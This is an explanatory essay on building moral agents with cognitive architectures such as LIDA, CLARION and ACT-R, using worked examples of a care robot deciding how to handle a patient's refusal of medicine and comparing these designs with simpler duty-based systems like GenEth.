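All of a LIDA agent's motivation comes from feelings. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory with a valence that is always positive or always negative, and the node's current activation measures the feeling's strength. Distress at running out of breath and relief at breathing again are therefore separate nodes. The agent acquires a value when a feeling becomes associated with a person, object, action or situation, and LIDA has no separate list of values. If perceiving a patient in pain regularly activates the robot's concern node, that association is the robot's negative valuation of her pain.

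A feeling can influence the choice at several points in the cycle. It helps bring back memories, and it adds activation to any coalition that includes it. Once broadcast, it strengthens the action templates that have it in their context. It can also change how the agent carries out the action, as when an angry person squeezes a can of soda harder than usual. Stronger feelings increase learning up to a point and then begin to interfere with it.

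New associations fade quickly unless the agent keeps attending to them, but the ones that last are not necessarily good. Wallach and colleagues warn that the agent may come to associate negative feelings with anyone outside its immediate group, which would produce prejudice. For example, if several confused patients shouted at a care robot, it might associate confusion itself with a negative feeling and start to avoid the people who most needed its help. They are also unsure whether a number or symbol representing fear, without any bodily reaction, would carry the full import of fear when the agent chooses what to do.

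### From a quick response to a deliberation

LIDA keeps rules in semantic memory, its store of general knowledge, and represents them the same way as everything else it knows. A rule has no effect until something in the current situation retrieves it. Wallach and colleagues imagine an employee who feels an urge to copy her company's Photoshop onto her computer at home. Because she already associates copying with stealing, the idea of copying the software retrieves the rule against stealing. An attention codelet then forms a coalition whose content is "don't copy Photoshop; that would be stealing". If this coalition wins the competition, the rule enters into her decision.

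An agent usually deliberates because a situation is new to it. In a familiar situation, some template fits well, and the agent acts on it within one cycle. When no template fits, proposals and objections come up over the following cycles. Someone whose software licence allows a copy at home may eventually install one without deliberating, but Wallach and colleagues hold that she must have deliberated about it at least once before it could become a habit.

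LIDA's form of deliberation comes from William James, who wrote in 1890 that a person acts on an idea once no objection to it remains. In LIDA, some attention codelets act as proposers, others as objectors and others as supporters. A proposal that reaches consciousness starts a timer. An objection stops and resets the timer, while a supporting reason or a new proposal restarts it from the beginning. If the timer runs out, the current proposal goes forward with a high activation, and the agent carries it out unless there is a crisis.

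Such an exchange could go on forever, so LIDA has ways to end it. A proposer, objector or supporter loses some activation each time its idea becomes conscious. The timer also runs for slightly less time after each restart, and a codelet that tracks an approaching deadline can shorten it further. Wallach and colleagues planned a supervising process that would detect when deliberation had gone on long enough and pick an option, but they had not implemented it.

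The agent may therefore act before it has dealt with every objection. Sometimes an objection is stronger than the proposal and outlasts it, and the agent has to think of a better proposal. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach and colleagues say that a strong constraint, such as the one against killing, can stay highly activated through its connections to shame or fear.

An agent can also test a plan by building a model of a possible situation in its working memory. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an architect who wants to save as many trees as possible on a wooded site. She can try different floor plans in her head and judge each by functional, aesthetic and moral standards before anyone cuts down a tree. A care robot might similarly simulate reminding the patient after lunch, recall that she usually sleeps then, and choose a later time.

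### The refusal in numbers

An example with invented numbers can show how these parts work together. Wallach and colleagues give no formula for a coalition's activation, so suppose that it equals the relevance of the coalition's content plus the strength of the feeling attached to that content.

The patient says she doesn't want her pill and starts talking about her daughter's visit. The robot has two negative feelings about the refusal, a reluctance to press her (strength 0.3) and concern about the missed dose, whose strength will vary. Its semantic memory contains a rule to report any missed dose of this medicine immediately. To keep the example short, suppose the timer runs out unless an objection, supporting reason or new proposal wins the cycle after a proposal. Whatever wins a cycle then loses half its activation, except the patient's conversation, which stays at 0.6 while she keeps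 talking.

| Cycle | What competes for attention | Weak concern (0.1) | Strong concern (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refusal (0.5 + reluctance) | 0.8, wins | 0.8, wins |
| 1 | The daughter's visit | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Proposal: remind her after lunch (0.5 + reluctance) | 0.8, wins | 0.8, wins |
| 2 | Proposal: notify the nurse (0.3 + concern) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | The daughter's visit | 0.6 | 0.6 |
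| 3 | Objection: the rule requires a report now (0.4 + concern) | 0.5 | 0.8, wins |
| 3 | Proposal: notify the nurse | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Proposal: remind her after lunch, now halved | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | The daughter's visit | 0.6, wins | 0.6 |

In the first cycle, the refusal wins and the robot lowers the cup. In the second, the winner is the proposal to remind the patient later, and the robot starts the timer. That proposal then cues retrieval of the reporting rule, and an objector forms a coalition around the rule.

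If the robot's concern is weak, the patient's conversation beats the objection in the third cycle, so the timer runs out and the robot schedules a reminder. If its concern is strong, the objection wins and stops the timer. In the fourth cycle, the proposal to notify the nurse has the highest activation, 0.7, so it wins and restarts the timer. No objection follows, and the robot calls the nurse. The rule and the patient's words are the same in both cases, but stronger concern reverses the robot's choice. At the human rate, even the longer version takes about a second, although Wallach and colleagues say that deliberate choices may take much longer.

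If the concern has an intermediate strength of 0.25, the objection reaches 0.65 and blocks the reminder, but the proposal to notify the nurse reaches only 0.55 and loses to the conversation. The robot then does nothing about the pill until the patient stops talking. It is therefore less helpful, at least for a while, than it would be if it were somewhat less concerned. Different numbers would close this gap, but the design makes such gaps possible. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that a weak proposal may lose out to other matters until the pressure to act disappears.

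### How the outcome changes later choices

When a LIDA agent acts, it creates an expectation codelet, which looks for differences between the predicted and actual results. A robot that has scheduled a reminder might expect the patient to take her pill after lunch. If she refuses again, the difference draws the robot's attention, and the robot becomes less likely to choose a later reminder in similar situations. If she takes the pill, it becomes more likely to do so.

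Rules can also become habits. If the agent often applies a rule in similar situations, it may form a new node in perceptual memory for that version of the rule, and the node gradually acquires links to negative feelings. After many missed doses, the robot might immediately recognise a refusal of this medicine as something to report. The node would then stop the robot from even considering giving only a reminder.

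This kind of learning improves the agent's moral conduct only if the agent has the right expectations. If a robot frightened a patient into taking her pill, and had predicted only that she would swallow it, the result would match the prediction and the robot would be more likely to frighten her again. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is morally neutral in itself. They expect learning to contribute to moral development only when the agent has already taken moral considerations into account in both its choice and its expectations. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, they compare the experience such an agent would need with what it takes to teach a young adult to be considerate.

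### What has been built

IDA was a complete working program, but in 2010 only parts of LIDA were running. Mechanisms for perceptual, episodic and procedural learning were at various stages of implementation, and nobody had yet designed one for learning what to attend to. Franklin's group had put off work on language until the rest of the model was running. LIDA also had no mechanism for mindreading, which Wallach and colleagues thought it would need in social settings. They still had to design the attention codelets to respond to morally relevant information, such as the expression on a patient's face.

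Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin later described a LIDA-based counterpart to the care robot in a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015). Their CareBot is a partly implemented agent that moves around a simple two-dimensional simulation with patients, a kitchen and a power outlet. It can fetch food, drink and medicine, and it alerts caregivers if a patient shows no vital signs. If one patient calls out while CareBot is bringing food to another, Madl and Franklin expect it to deliver the food first, because the nearby patient and the current goal form the stronger coalition. A call signalling a medical emergency would have a much higher activation and take priority.

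Madl and Franklin then suppose that the patient has diabetes and the food he asked for is a very sugary dessert. CareBot's engineers would have to program in the extra knowledge needed for this case. Sugary food would activate a "concern" node, and an action template would respond to concern by alerting a caregiver or doctor. The engineers would therefore have already decided that sugar is a cause for concern and that concern is a reason to call someone. If nobody answered, the robot would have to deliberate about whether to respect the patient's wishes or protect his health. LIDA could not yet do that in 2015. It could choose an action within a single cycle, but deliberation of the kind James described had run only in IDA.

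Madl and Franklin also propose a set of moral tests, adapted from ordinary software testing. Before adding a function, engineers write down situations in which it would apply and the acceptable outcomes, and they repeat all the tests after every later change. If a new instruction to recharge led the robot to leave a patient who had fallen, the test for falls would reveal the problem. They also suggest running the tests while the robot is in use and switching it off if it fails one. This is useful advice, but it applies equally well to a robot that doesn't resemble a human mind.

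Suereth (2024), in *Caring in AI*, argued that LIDA could be a starting point for a robot that helps in a clinic. Its attention codelets could give priority to the patient in a waiting room who needs help most urgently, and its action selection could favour gestures that patients see as caring. Suereth considers only the carer's outward behaviour, deliberately setting aside what it feels, and did not build or test an agent. Other researchers have applied global workspace theory, on which LIDA is based, to language models. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) offers a way to check for global-workspace computation inside one.

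### Which steps do moral work?

Most of LIDA's moral content is in the strengths of its feelings, the rules in its memory and the kinds of information its attention codelets look for. If its designers got these wrong, or it learned the wrong ones from experience, an agent could go through every step of the cycle and still treat patients badly. The model of the situation and the predictions about outcomes also matter, because the robot can't respond well to a refusal it has misunderstood. But any competent care robot needs some version of both, whether or not its architecture is humanlike.

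The timing is mainly meant to make the architecture resemble the mind. An engineer could make each cycle last 30 milliseconds or a second, and the same coalitions would win in the example above, as long as the robot kept up with events. A robot also has no obvious moral need for overlapping cycles or for separate stores of recent and older episodes, though both may have practical uses.

It is less clear whether the competition for attention helps an agent make moral decisions. An agent in a complicated setting cannot consider everything it perceives before it acts. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach and colleagues point out that such an agent needs to recognise when a situation is ethically significant, separate essential from inessential information, and judge whether it knows enough, all in the time available. They think the competition and broadcast matter much more for these tasks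 than for applying rules to information the agent already has.

The same competition can keep a relevant consideration out of the decision. In the example, the robot with weak concern never considered the reporting rule, because the patient's conversation had higher activation. A program with twenty rules could quickly check them all before every action. Designers could give the important rules stronger links to feelings, as Wallach and colleagues suggest for the rule against killing, but then they would have to predict how strong the competing content might become.

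LIDA's way of ending deliberation is also questionable. An agent that must act in time needs a stopping rule, but a deadline would be enough. In LIDA, an objection loses activation each time it comes to mind, whether or not the agent has answered it. This may well describe how people talk themselves into things, but in a care robot it could mean that a patient's refusal counted for less each time the robot considered it. An engineer could exempt refusals from this loss, which would probably make the robot better, though less realistic if people do work the way LIDA describes.

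Some evidence suggests that a workspace can be useful apart from its likeness to the mind. *An artificial consciousness model and its relations with philosophy of mind* (Garrido-Merchan, Molina and Mendoza, 2020) reports from a large set of experiments that an autonomous agent can benefit from an architecture with a global workspace. The model also includes attention, feelings, preferences and a memory for beliefs and past experiences, so the benefit may not come from the workspace itself. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (2025) hypothesizes that repeated selection and broadcast help an agent deal with a world that changes in real time. Neither claim is specifically about moral conduct.

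*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes software agents in which parallel monitors compete and the winning signal is broadcast to the rest of the system. The paper traces this design to Baars and LIDA but presents it as "an engineering pattern rather than a cognitive model". A designer can evidently use the competition and the broadcast without adopting the rest of LIDA's psychology.

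Wallach and colleagues ask whether their mechanisms might meet the practical demands of moral decision making even if people function differently. They also wonder whether proposers and objectors are too simple to capture how people handle conflicting rules, and acknowledge that researchers may eventually show that global workspace theory does not adequately explain human cognition. LIDA could then no longer be defended as a realistic model of human cognitive processes, but a care robot built on it would still respond to its patients in the same way.

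## How have moral agents built on cognitive architectures performed?

Researchers have built few moral agents on cognitive architectures, and most could make only one or two kinds of choice. Hajdas (2025), in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, reviewed nine that had actually run, and knew of no earlier review devoted to working systems. Three of them model how people judge or behave, and the other six are attempts to build agents that behave well.

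| Architecture | Aim | What the agent decided | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARION | Model people | How permissible it is to sacrifice one person to save several | Comparison with human ratings and response times |
| eBICA | Model people | Whether to hit, yield to, greet or ignore another agent | Comparison of groups with and without human players |
| MONE | Model people | Whether to eat an apple that belongs to someone else | Count of stolen apples over three runs |
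| ACT-R | Behave well | How to talk someone round about COVID-19 | Questionnaires from users |
| DIARC | Behave well | Whether to photograph the people in a room | Check of the robot's behaviour and logs |
| LIDA | Behave well | Whether to finish feeding one patient when another calls | A simulation with no formal test |
| Soar | Behave well | Whether to grant a request for food | Check that it chose the highest-scoring option |
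| ARCADIA | Behave well | Which of two coloured keys to carry | Check that it left the forbidden key alone |
| Cogent | Behave well | Whether a drone should carry out a lethal strike | Engineers' inspection of its reasoning |

The review is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. One student wrote it in ten weeks and did not independently verify the original researchers' claims. The only architectures named in the search terms were ACT-R, Soar and LIDA, so the search could have missed an agent built on another architecture if the paper describing it never used the phrase "cognitive architecture". Hajdas also excluded systems that use neural networks, which rules out most of recent machine learning and seems inconsistent with including MONE, a neural model of the brain. A broader survey of artificial moral agents by Cervantes and colleagues (2020) shares only two studies with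 the thesis.

### CLARION's two levels and its motives

Ron Sun has been developing CLARION for about three decades, mainly to explain human psychology. It keeps knowledge at two levels. Explicit knowledge consists of rules and facts that a person could state, while implicit knowledge is more like a skill that guides behaviour but is hard to put into words. Both levels contribute to action and reasoning, and they can disagree.

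Sun describes learning in CLARION as mostly reinforcement learning, supplemented by a process that extracts explicit rules. For example, a care robot might find by trial and error that patients accept a pill more readily after a drink of water. Initially, it would only tend to offer water before the pill. Once it had extracted the rule "offer water first", it could explain what it was doing and reason about whether the rule suited a patient who has trouble swallowing.

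CLARION also includes a theory of motivation. Its agents have drives, such as the desire for affiliation, and set their goals in response to them, whereas many models of thinking start with a goal that the programmer supplies. Sun bases the architecture's treatment of emotion, personality and morality on this motivational system. Two simulated people could therefore know the same facts and rules but judge an action differently because one cares more about belonging to the group.

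Sun and Helie (2012), in *Psychologically Realistic Cognitive Agents*, reported that CLARION captured many regularities in how people categorise, reason inductively and under uncertainty, and make decisions. That record makes its mechanisms somewhat more credible in a new domain than one invented to fit a single moral experiment.

### Two explanations of the same verdicts

Bretz and Sun (2018) applied CLARION to moral psychology in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway vehicle at the cost of one life. In one version, the person who intervenes pushes a man onto the tracks, and in another they press a button that drops him there. People tend to object more to the push, even though the number of deaths is the same, and psychologists want to know why.

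One explanation, associated with Joshua Greene, is that emotion and reason conflict. People have a fast emotional reaction against the harm and reason more slowly about how many lives it would save. The theory predicts response times as well as verdicts, since someone who approves of the push has to overcome the emotional reaction first. Bretz and Sun built this theory into a model using CLARION's action and reasoning subsystems.

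They developed their own explanation from CLARION's account of motivation. In their view, implicit and explicit processes interact in every judgement, and the person's motives influence the result. They reject the sharp division between emotion and reason. Someone who condemns the push may, on this view, be partly following a rule she could state, and someone who approves of it may be moved by concern for the people on the track.

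Both models rated how permissible an action was on a graded scale and produced simulated response times, which Bretz and Sun compared with human data. According to Hajdas, the conflict model reproduced some of the human pattern but failed on impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct. The motivational model captured all the main features. Bretz and Sun reported that their theory explained the data originally supporting the conflict theory, along with a wider range of findings.

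The motivational model did better than its rival on the rival theory's own data, which is a good result. But accounting for existing findings is easier than predicting new ones, particularly when a modeller can adjust the strengths of a model's many drives. A stricter test would set those strengths using one group of people, then use them unchanged to predict another group's answers to unfamiliar dilemmas. Hajdas records no such test, so the motivational model has broader coverage than its rival, but whether it would succeed on new data is still unknown.

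CLARION also ran both the better and the worse model, so the comparison supports a theory of motives but provides much less evidence about the architecture. The comparison did not include a simple statistical model, with perhaps one term for the number of lives and another for whether the agent touches the victim. Such a model might have fitted the ratings about as well, although it would explain less. The next steps that Hajdas lists from the paper include everyday moral situations and the influence of culture.

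The two other models of people in the review are narrower. In Alexei Samsonovich's eBICA (2013), agents compete for status in a small group, and learned expectations about normal behaviour can override an emotional impulse to hit someone. The agents formed humanlike hierarchies, but Hajdas found no specific performance figures. Alessio Plebe's MONE (2015) is a model of brain areas that learns not to steal. The agent sees an apple and either eats it or leaves it, and the disapproval of others produces something like guilt. In later runs the agent is hungry, to test whether it still follows the norm when tempted. MONE is the only one of the nine whose moral framework changed with experience, though stealing is the only wrong it can commit.

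### Learning when to trust a rule

Rules and cost-benefit reasoning both go wrong sometimes, so it would help to learn when to rely on each. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023), in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, proposed that people learn this from experience. Their model learns how much weight to give each strategy. In the model, a person who breaks a rule for the greater good and gets a bad result will rely more on rules next time, perhaps in a quite different situation. They reported that a large online experiment confirmed the model's predictions about how people learn. They suggested that the same design could make AI systems safer, but their evidence concerned people.

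This model is far smaller than CLARION, but it is still meant to describe a process in the human mind. A design can therefore be cognitively realistic in one respect even if it has few mechanisms.

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, studied how the learning works. They took the distinction Cushman used, between learning from past success and predicting from a causal model, and applied it at a higher level, to the choice between moral strategies.

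The 130 participants imagined working for a railway when a wagon full of pathogens and explosives ran out of control. They could send it towards a reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people with a disease that kills about 2% of its victims, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. Their employer had told them always to obey closure signs, so following the rules meant choosing the reservoir, although cost-benefit reasoning favoured the closed track, where one person would probably die rather than about two.

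Each participant made this choice 125 times. On 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the other way. Whichever way it went, the wagon had a chance of doing harm that drifted during the experiment.

The computer error separates the two kinds of learning. A participant might send the wagon towards her colleague, only for an error to divert it to the reservoir, where it hurts nobody. A *model-free* learner credits the strategy she used and becomes more likely to use it again. A *model-based* learner credits the reservoir and becomes more likely to follow the rule, because that is the more reliable way to get the wagon there.

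Tahmasebi and colleagues put this into equations. An outcome R is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. After each trial, the model-free value Q of the chosen strategy moves towards the outcome by a fraction α, the learning rate:

new Q = old Q + α(R − old Q).

The model-based learner updates a value V for the place where the wagon ended up, using the same formula, and then works out the value of each strategy:

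Q(costs) = 0.7 × V(colleague) + 0.3 × V(reservoir)

Q(rules) = 0.3 × V(colleague) + 0.7 × V(reservoir).

A weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model-based values count in the final choice. The agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose the strategy with the higher combined value.

If every value starts at 0 and α is 0.5 in the trial just described, the model-free value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0.5 and that of rules stays at 0. The value of the reservoir also rises to 0.5, which gives model-based values of 0.15 for cost-benefit reasoning and 0.35 for rules. With w at 0.45, the combined values are about 0.34 for cost-benefit reasoning and 0.16 for rules. This person would lean towards a strategy that had worked only because of a computer error. She would need a w above about 0.71 to lean towards rules.

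Tahmasebi and colleagues estimated the figure of 0.45 as an average across their participants, with large differences between individuals. When the wagon went where they sent it, people repeated their previous choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After a computer error, the outcome had no detectable effect on whether they repeated their choice, as expected if the two kinds of learning had opposing effects.

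The effect is statistically clear but small. Participants repeated their previous choice almost nine times in ten, whatever the outcome. Because the experiment used a single dilemma, the researchers also could not entirely rule out that participants learned to prefer a particular track or key rather than a moral strategy. When asked which track a consistent rule-follower would choose, 70% said the reservoir, so a sizeable minority did not interpret the options as they are defined in the model.

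Other experiments from the group make the strategy explanation more plausible. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learning carried over to a real decision about donating money. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Falk Lieder, describes four experiments in which people came to rely more on whichever strategy had produced morally better consequences "in their view".

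Those last three words matter when building the model into a machine. People bring their own standard of a good outcome, but an engineer would have to give the robot one, just as a LIDA agent needs the right expectations before it can learn to behave better. Someone has to decide what counts as a cost before the model can adjust the balance between rules and costs.

### Agents meant to behave well

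Only one agent in this group, a conversational one, was studied with human participants. *A Storytelling Robot managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* (Augello, Citta and colleagues, 2021) describes an animated character, controlled by ACT-R, that talked with people about COVID-19. ACT-R's memory makes items easier to retrieve when they relate to the current topic, and the agent used this to choose its next line from a prepared set. It could tell a story, frame a fact in a particular way or offer a rhetorical argument, and a model of needs guided whether it used persuasion at all. When a user reported an allergy, the agent stopped insisting on a mask.

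The researchers drew on Aristotle's ethics and gave the agent an open-minded character, hoping this would also make it more convincing. ICAR-CNR's *Ethical Persuasive Robot*, a page from the laboratory that built the agent, reports 63 participants, while Hajdas reports 64. Participants talked with the agent and then rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging it was. According to Hajdas, they became more willing to reconsider their beliefs, though some noticed that the storytelling clashed with the agent's moral stance. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and reached no firm conclusion about how effective ACT-R was for this purpose.

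These ratings measure the impression the agent made, so a charming agent that gave bad advice might also score well. Making people reconsider their beliefs is an improvement only if the beliefs were mistaken. The allergy case is better evidence of moral sensitivity, but the designers wrote the available responses in advance.

Jackson and colleagues (2021) tested a physical robot built on DIARC, an architecture for robots that must operate on their own for long periods. The robot's task was to enforce social distancing by entering rooms and photographing the people inside. It had different norms for different places. When the task would have required it to take its camera into a washroom, it refused and explained why. The researchers counted the refusal as a success and checked the robot's logs to see whether it could plan its actions and justify disobedience.

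This is probably the most impressive demonstration of the six, because the robot had to recognise a real place and connect it with a norm. But the researchers chose DIARC because it suited robots, and a task planner that took account of norms produced the refusal. The result does not depend on people planning in the same way. The washroom demonstration also shows only that the mechanism worked where its designers expected it to, and a robot with the same norms might still photograph someone undressing in an office.

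Van Dang and colleagues (2017) built a home robot whose task is the closest counterpart to the case of the patient who refuses her pill. The robot used Soar and had health information about each member of a simulated family. When someone asked for food, it could obey, refuse, or offer something else. It scored these options and chose the one with the highest score, which was all it had to do to pass the test. The test checked whether the robot calculated correctly, so if the designers had mistakenly given a sugary dessert the highest score for a person with diabetes, the robot would have passed by serving it.

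Paul Bello and Will Bridewell used ARCADIA, an architecture centred on attention and intentional action, to study self-control. Their agent carries a green key back to its base, which counts as the moral action, and on the way it resists taking a yellow key that it wants but should leave alone. The programmers had specified in advance that the two actions conflict, so the agent did not have to work this out itself. Bello and Bridewell call the model an incomplete prototype. They argue that an agent needs self-control whichever moral theory it follows, since an agent that cannot resist temptation will fail both to keep its duties and to maximise welfare.

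The review missed an especially clear example of an agent that can pass a test without much moral ability. *Ethical Test Driven Development* (Highstead, West and colleagues, 2020) describes an ACT-R agent that controls a railway switch. The development method resembles the moral tests that Madl and Franklin proposed for CareBot, except that philosophers supply the tests and programmers write just enough code to pass each new one.

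The agent began with no code, and a tram killed one person. The programmers then made it throw the switch every time, which worked until a test put someone on the other track. Their next version looked for an empty track. The final version compared the number of people on each track, sent the tram towards the smaller group, and passed all five tests.

The agent was bound to pass its test, because the programmers revised it until it did. Validating a model requires evidence that nobody used to build it, and Highstead and colleagues describe a case where theirs would fail. If the agent could stop the tram only by pushing a large man off a bridge, counting deaths would favour the push, which most people reject. They conclude that a humanlike moral agent needs a model of how people choose between moral systems, which is roughly what Maier and colleagues later tried to provide. The agent they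 built decides by comparing two numbers, which a programmer could write in one line without ACT-R.

### How far the review's findings hold

Hajdas found that no two of the nine systems used the same architecture. That isn't true of the whole field, since Highstead and colleagues and the storytelling agent both used ACT-R. But those two teams had almost nothing else in common, so neither could build on the other's results. When the architecture, moral theory, task and team all change from one study to the next, nobody can tell which of them affected the results.

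The small number of available actions is a more serious weakness. Hajdas partly blames the effort of learning a cognitive architecture, and suggests that this is why so many researchers settle for simple prohibitions. Madl and Franklin, for instance, gave their LIDA agent simple constraints because they judged full ethical theories too hard to implement. The resulting agents often combine a complicated model of the mind with a very simple morality. If such an agent behaves well, the simple morality may be the main reason.

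All three models of people were compared in some way with findings about people or their brains, but of the six agents meant to behave well, only the storytelling agent had a dedicated study. Hajdas nevertheless concludes that cognitive architectures are "conditionally suitable" for moral reasoning, mainly because engineers can trace their decisions. The thesis also cites Cervantes and colleagues for this advantage. The DIARC robot's logs and Cogent's visual displays partly support the claim about tracing decisions. They helped the engineers who built the systems, but neither study measured whether a patient or a nurse could follow the explanation.

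*MoralityGym* (2026) now offers a shared benchmark for agents that make a series of decisions. It represents moral requirements as ordered sequences of norms. All nine systems predate it, so their published results do not include scores on it. It relies on the trolley problem, which it defends as a structured and reproducible way to study moral decisions. Hajdas objects that the trolley problem bears little resemblance to the moral difficulties of health care or content moderation. A shared benchmark would let researchers compare agents, but a high score would not mean that an agent was ready to look after patients.

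### The missing comparison

None of the nine studies compared a cognitively realistic agent with a simpler one on the same moral task. Bretz and Sun compared two psychological theories on one architecture. Yilmaz and Sivaraj, who built Cogent (2019), ran one agent that followed duties and another that maximised welfare, both on the same platform. Hajdas remarks that many of the systems, especially those meant to behave well, do not improve on existing solutions without a cognitive architecture. This is a reader's judgement rather than a measurement, but it counts against the stronger claims made for these designs.

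Hajdas recommends testing several cognitive architectures on identical moral tasks. That would help researchers choose between LIDA and Soar, but someone deciding whether to use a cognitive architecture at all most needs a comparison with an agent that lacks one. For that comparison, two care robots would need the same sensors, medical records and set of possible actions. One would choose actions using a LIDA cycle or CLARION's drives, and the other using a short list of duties. Nurses who did not know which robot was which could then judge how each handled patients' refusals that neither team had seen during development.

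Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) proposed a test that could form part of such a comparison. They reason that morally motivated behaviour should persist even as the agent has to give up more for it, so they measure how much an agent's good conduct changes as the sacrifice grows. Because the test looks only at behaviour, researchers can use it on people and on machines of any design. They tried it on agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, a method that isn't designed to copy human psychology. To test the two care robots, researchers might make each call to the nurse use more of the battery and record when the robot stopped calling. A simple timer that phoned the nurse would keep calling until the battery died, so researchers would have to score persistence together with how well each robot handled the unfamiliar refusals.

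## What can simpler designs do, and where do they fail?

A timer that phones the nurse after a second refusal costs little, and anyone who reads its instructions can predict what it will do. Engineers who prefer simpler moral agents hope to keep these advantages in a robot that can handle more than one kind of refusal. A short list of rules or duties is cheap to build and run, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An engineer can trace a decision to the rule that produced it. If there are few enough possible inputs, a computer can check them all before the robot meets a patient. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving a system's executive decisions to rational, symbolic components because engineers can then verify its choices.

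An agent that behaves predictably may still behave badly. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, count determinism as an advantage of building an agent on a single ethical theory, but object that the agent will then oppose everyone who holds a different theory. It can also be hard to tell what a machine's moral principles are. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 ethical machines, some of which existed only as detailed descriptions. After several rounds of discussion, their reviewers still could not agree on which type of ethical theory four of the papers used.

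### Duties as numbers

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built some of the best-known simple moral agents. Their EthEl system, from the late 2000s, had almost the same job as the care robot. It reminded a patient to take her medicine and decided when to report a refusal to the person overseeing her care. It weighed duties to avoid harm, do good and respect her autonomy, and adjusted their strength as time passed after the missed dose.

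*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that learns a principle for a particular domain from ethicists' verdicts. An ethicist first identifies the morally relevant features of two possible actions, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature gives rise to a duty to minimise or maximise it. The ethicist scores each action on each duty with a whole number, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A *case* consists of the preferred action's scores minus the other action's scores.

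In one of their cases, a car can take control from its driver, who is moving into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. Taking control and leaving the driver alone score the same on preventing a collision and staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone scores 1 on respect for autonomy and taking control scores −1. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the case is represented as (0, 0, 2).

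GenEth starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other, which makes them all equal. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer approves any case with its verdict reversed. After this first case, the principle is

Δautonomy ≥ −1,

where Δ is the first action's score minus the second's. An action is therefore preferable if it is no more than one point worse for the driver's autonomy.

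In the next case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take control. This case is (0, 2, −2), which the first principle wrongly excludes. When raising the minimums shuts out a case that the principle should cover, GenEth adds an alternative clause. The principle becomes

Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1).

After six cases, the system had five clauses. The main advantage of this technique, called inductive logic programming, is that the car can justify a decision by citing the clause that determined it and the ethicists' cases from which that clause was learned.

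The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must have missed a feature or used too coarse a scale. For example, an ethicist might want the care robot to ask again when a patient refuses a pill because she is on the phone, but not when she refuses it because it makes her dizzy. If both refusals had the same scores, GenEth would prompt the ethicist to explain the difference.

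### The refusal with three duties

Suppose the care robot has duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, each scored from −2 to 2. The invented scores below list the duties in that order for two cases, one where the patient refuses a vitamin tablet and one where the patient refuses a heart medicine.

| Option | Vitamin tablet | Heart medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | (0, −1, 2) | (−2, −1, 2) |
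| Remind her later | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Notify the nurse | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) |

The ethicists give three verdicts. For the vitamin, they prefer a later reminder to notifying the nurse, which gives (0, 0, 2), and to accepting the refusal, which gives (0, 2, −1). For the heart medicine, they prefer notifying the nurse to a later reminder, which gives (2, 0, −2). Following GenEth's procedure by hand produces this principle:

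Δharm avoidance ≥ 1, or (Δharm avoidance ≥ −1 and Δgood ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1).

One action is preferable to another if it is at least one point better at avoiding harm, or if it is no more than one point worse on any duty. The robot therefore schedules a reminder for the vitamin and calls the nurse about the heart medicine. It also correctly ranks a pair it never learned from, preferring to notify the nurse rather than accept the refusal of the heart medicine, because the differences in duty scores are (3, 2, −3). In the LIDA version, the patient's talk about her daughter could keep the reporting rule out of the robot's decision. Here, that talk has no influence unless someone gives it a score.

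Each action has 5³ = 125 possible profiles, so there are 125² = 15,625 ordered pairs of profiles. A computer can go through them all in well under a second. The results are instructive:

- In 11,532 pairs, one action is preferable and the other is not.
- In 3,733 pairs, each action counts as preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie.
- In 360 pairs, neither action is preferable.

In all 360 pairs of actions that the principle doesn't rank, the two actions are equal on harm, but one is at least two points better at doing good and the other is at least two points better for autonomy. Accepting the patient's refusal of the vitamin and notifying the nurse are one such pair. The missing ranking doesn't matter as long as the robot can remind the patient later, but if the robot is about to leave for the day, the principle doesn't determine which of the two it should do.

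The check also shows that the robot will always choose an action that is two points better than another at avoiding harm, even if it is four points worse on each of the other two duties. The robot might then confine a patient to her room for a modest gain in safety. None of the three training cases involved this kind of trade-off. A computer can find every pair of actions that does, but people still have to decide which results are acceptable.

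The published driving principle has a similar problem. Any advantage either in staying in lane or in preventing imminent harm to a person is enough to make an action preferable. An action that keeps the car in its lane could therefore tie with one that saves someone from being hit. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and expect more cases to refine the principle.

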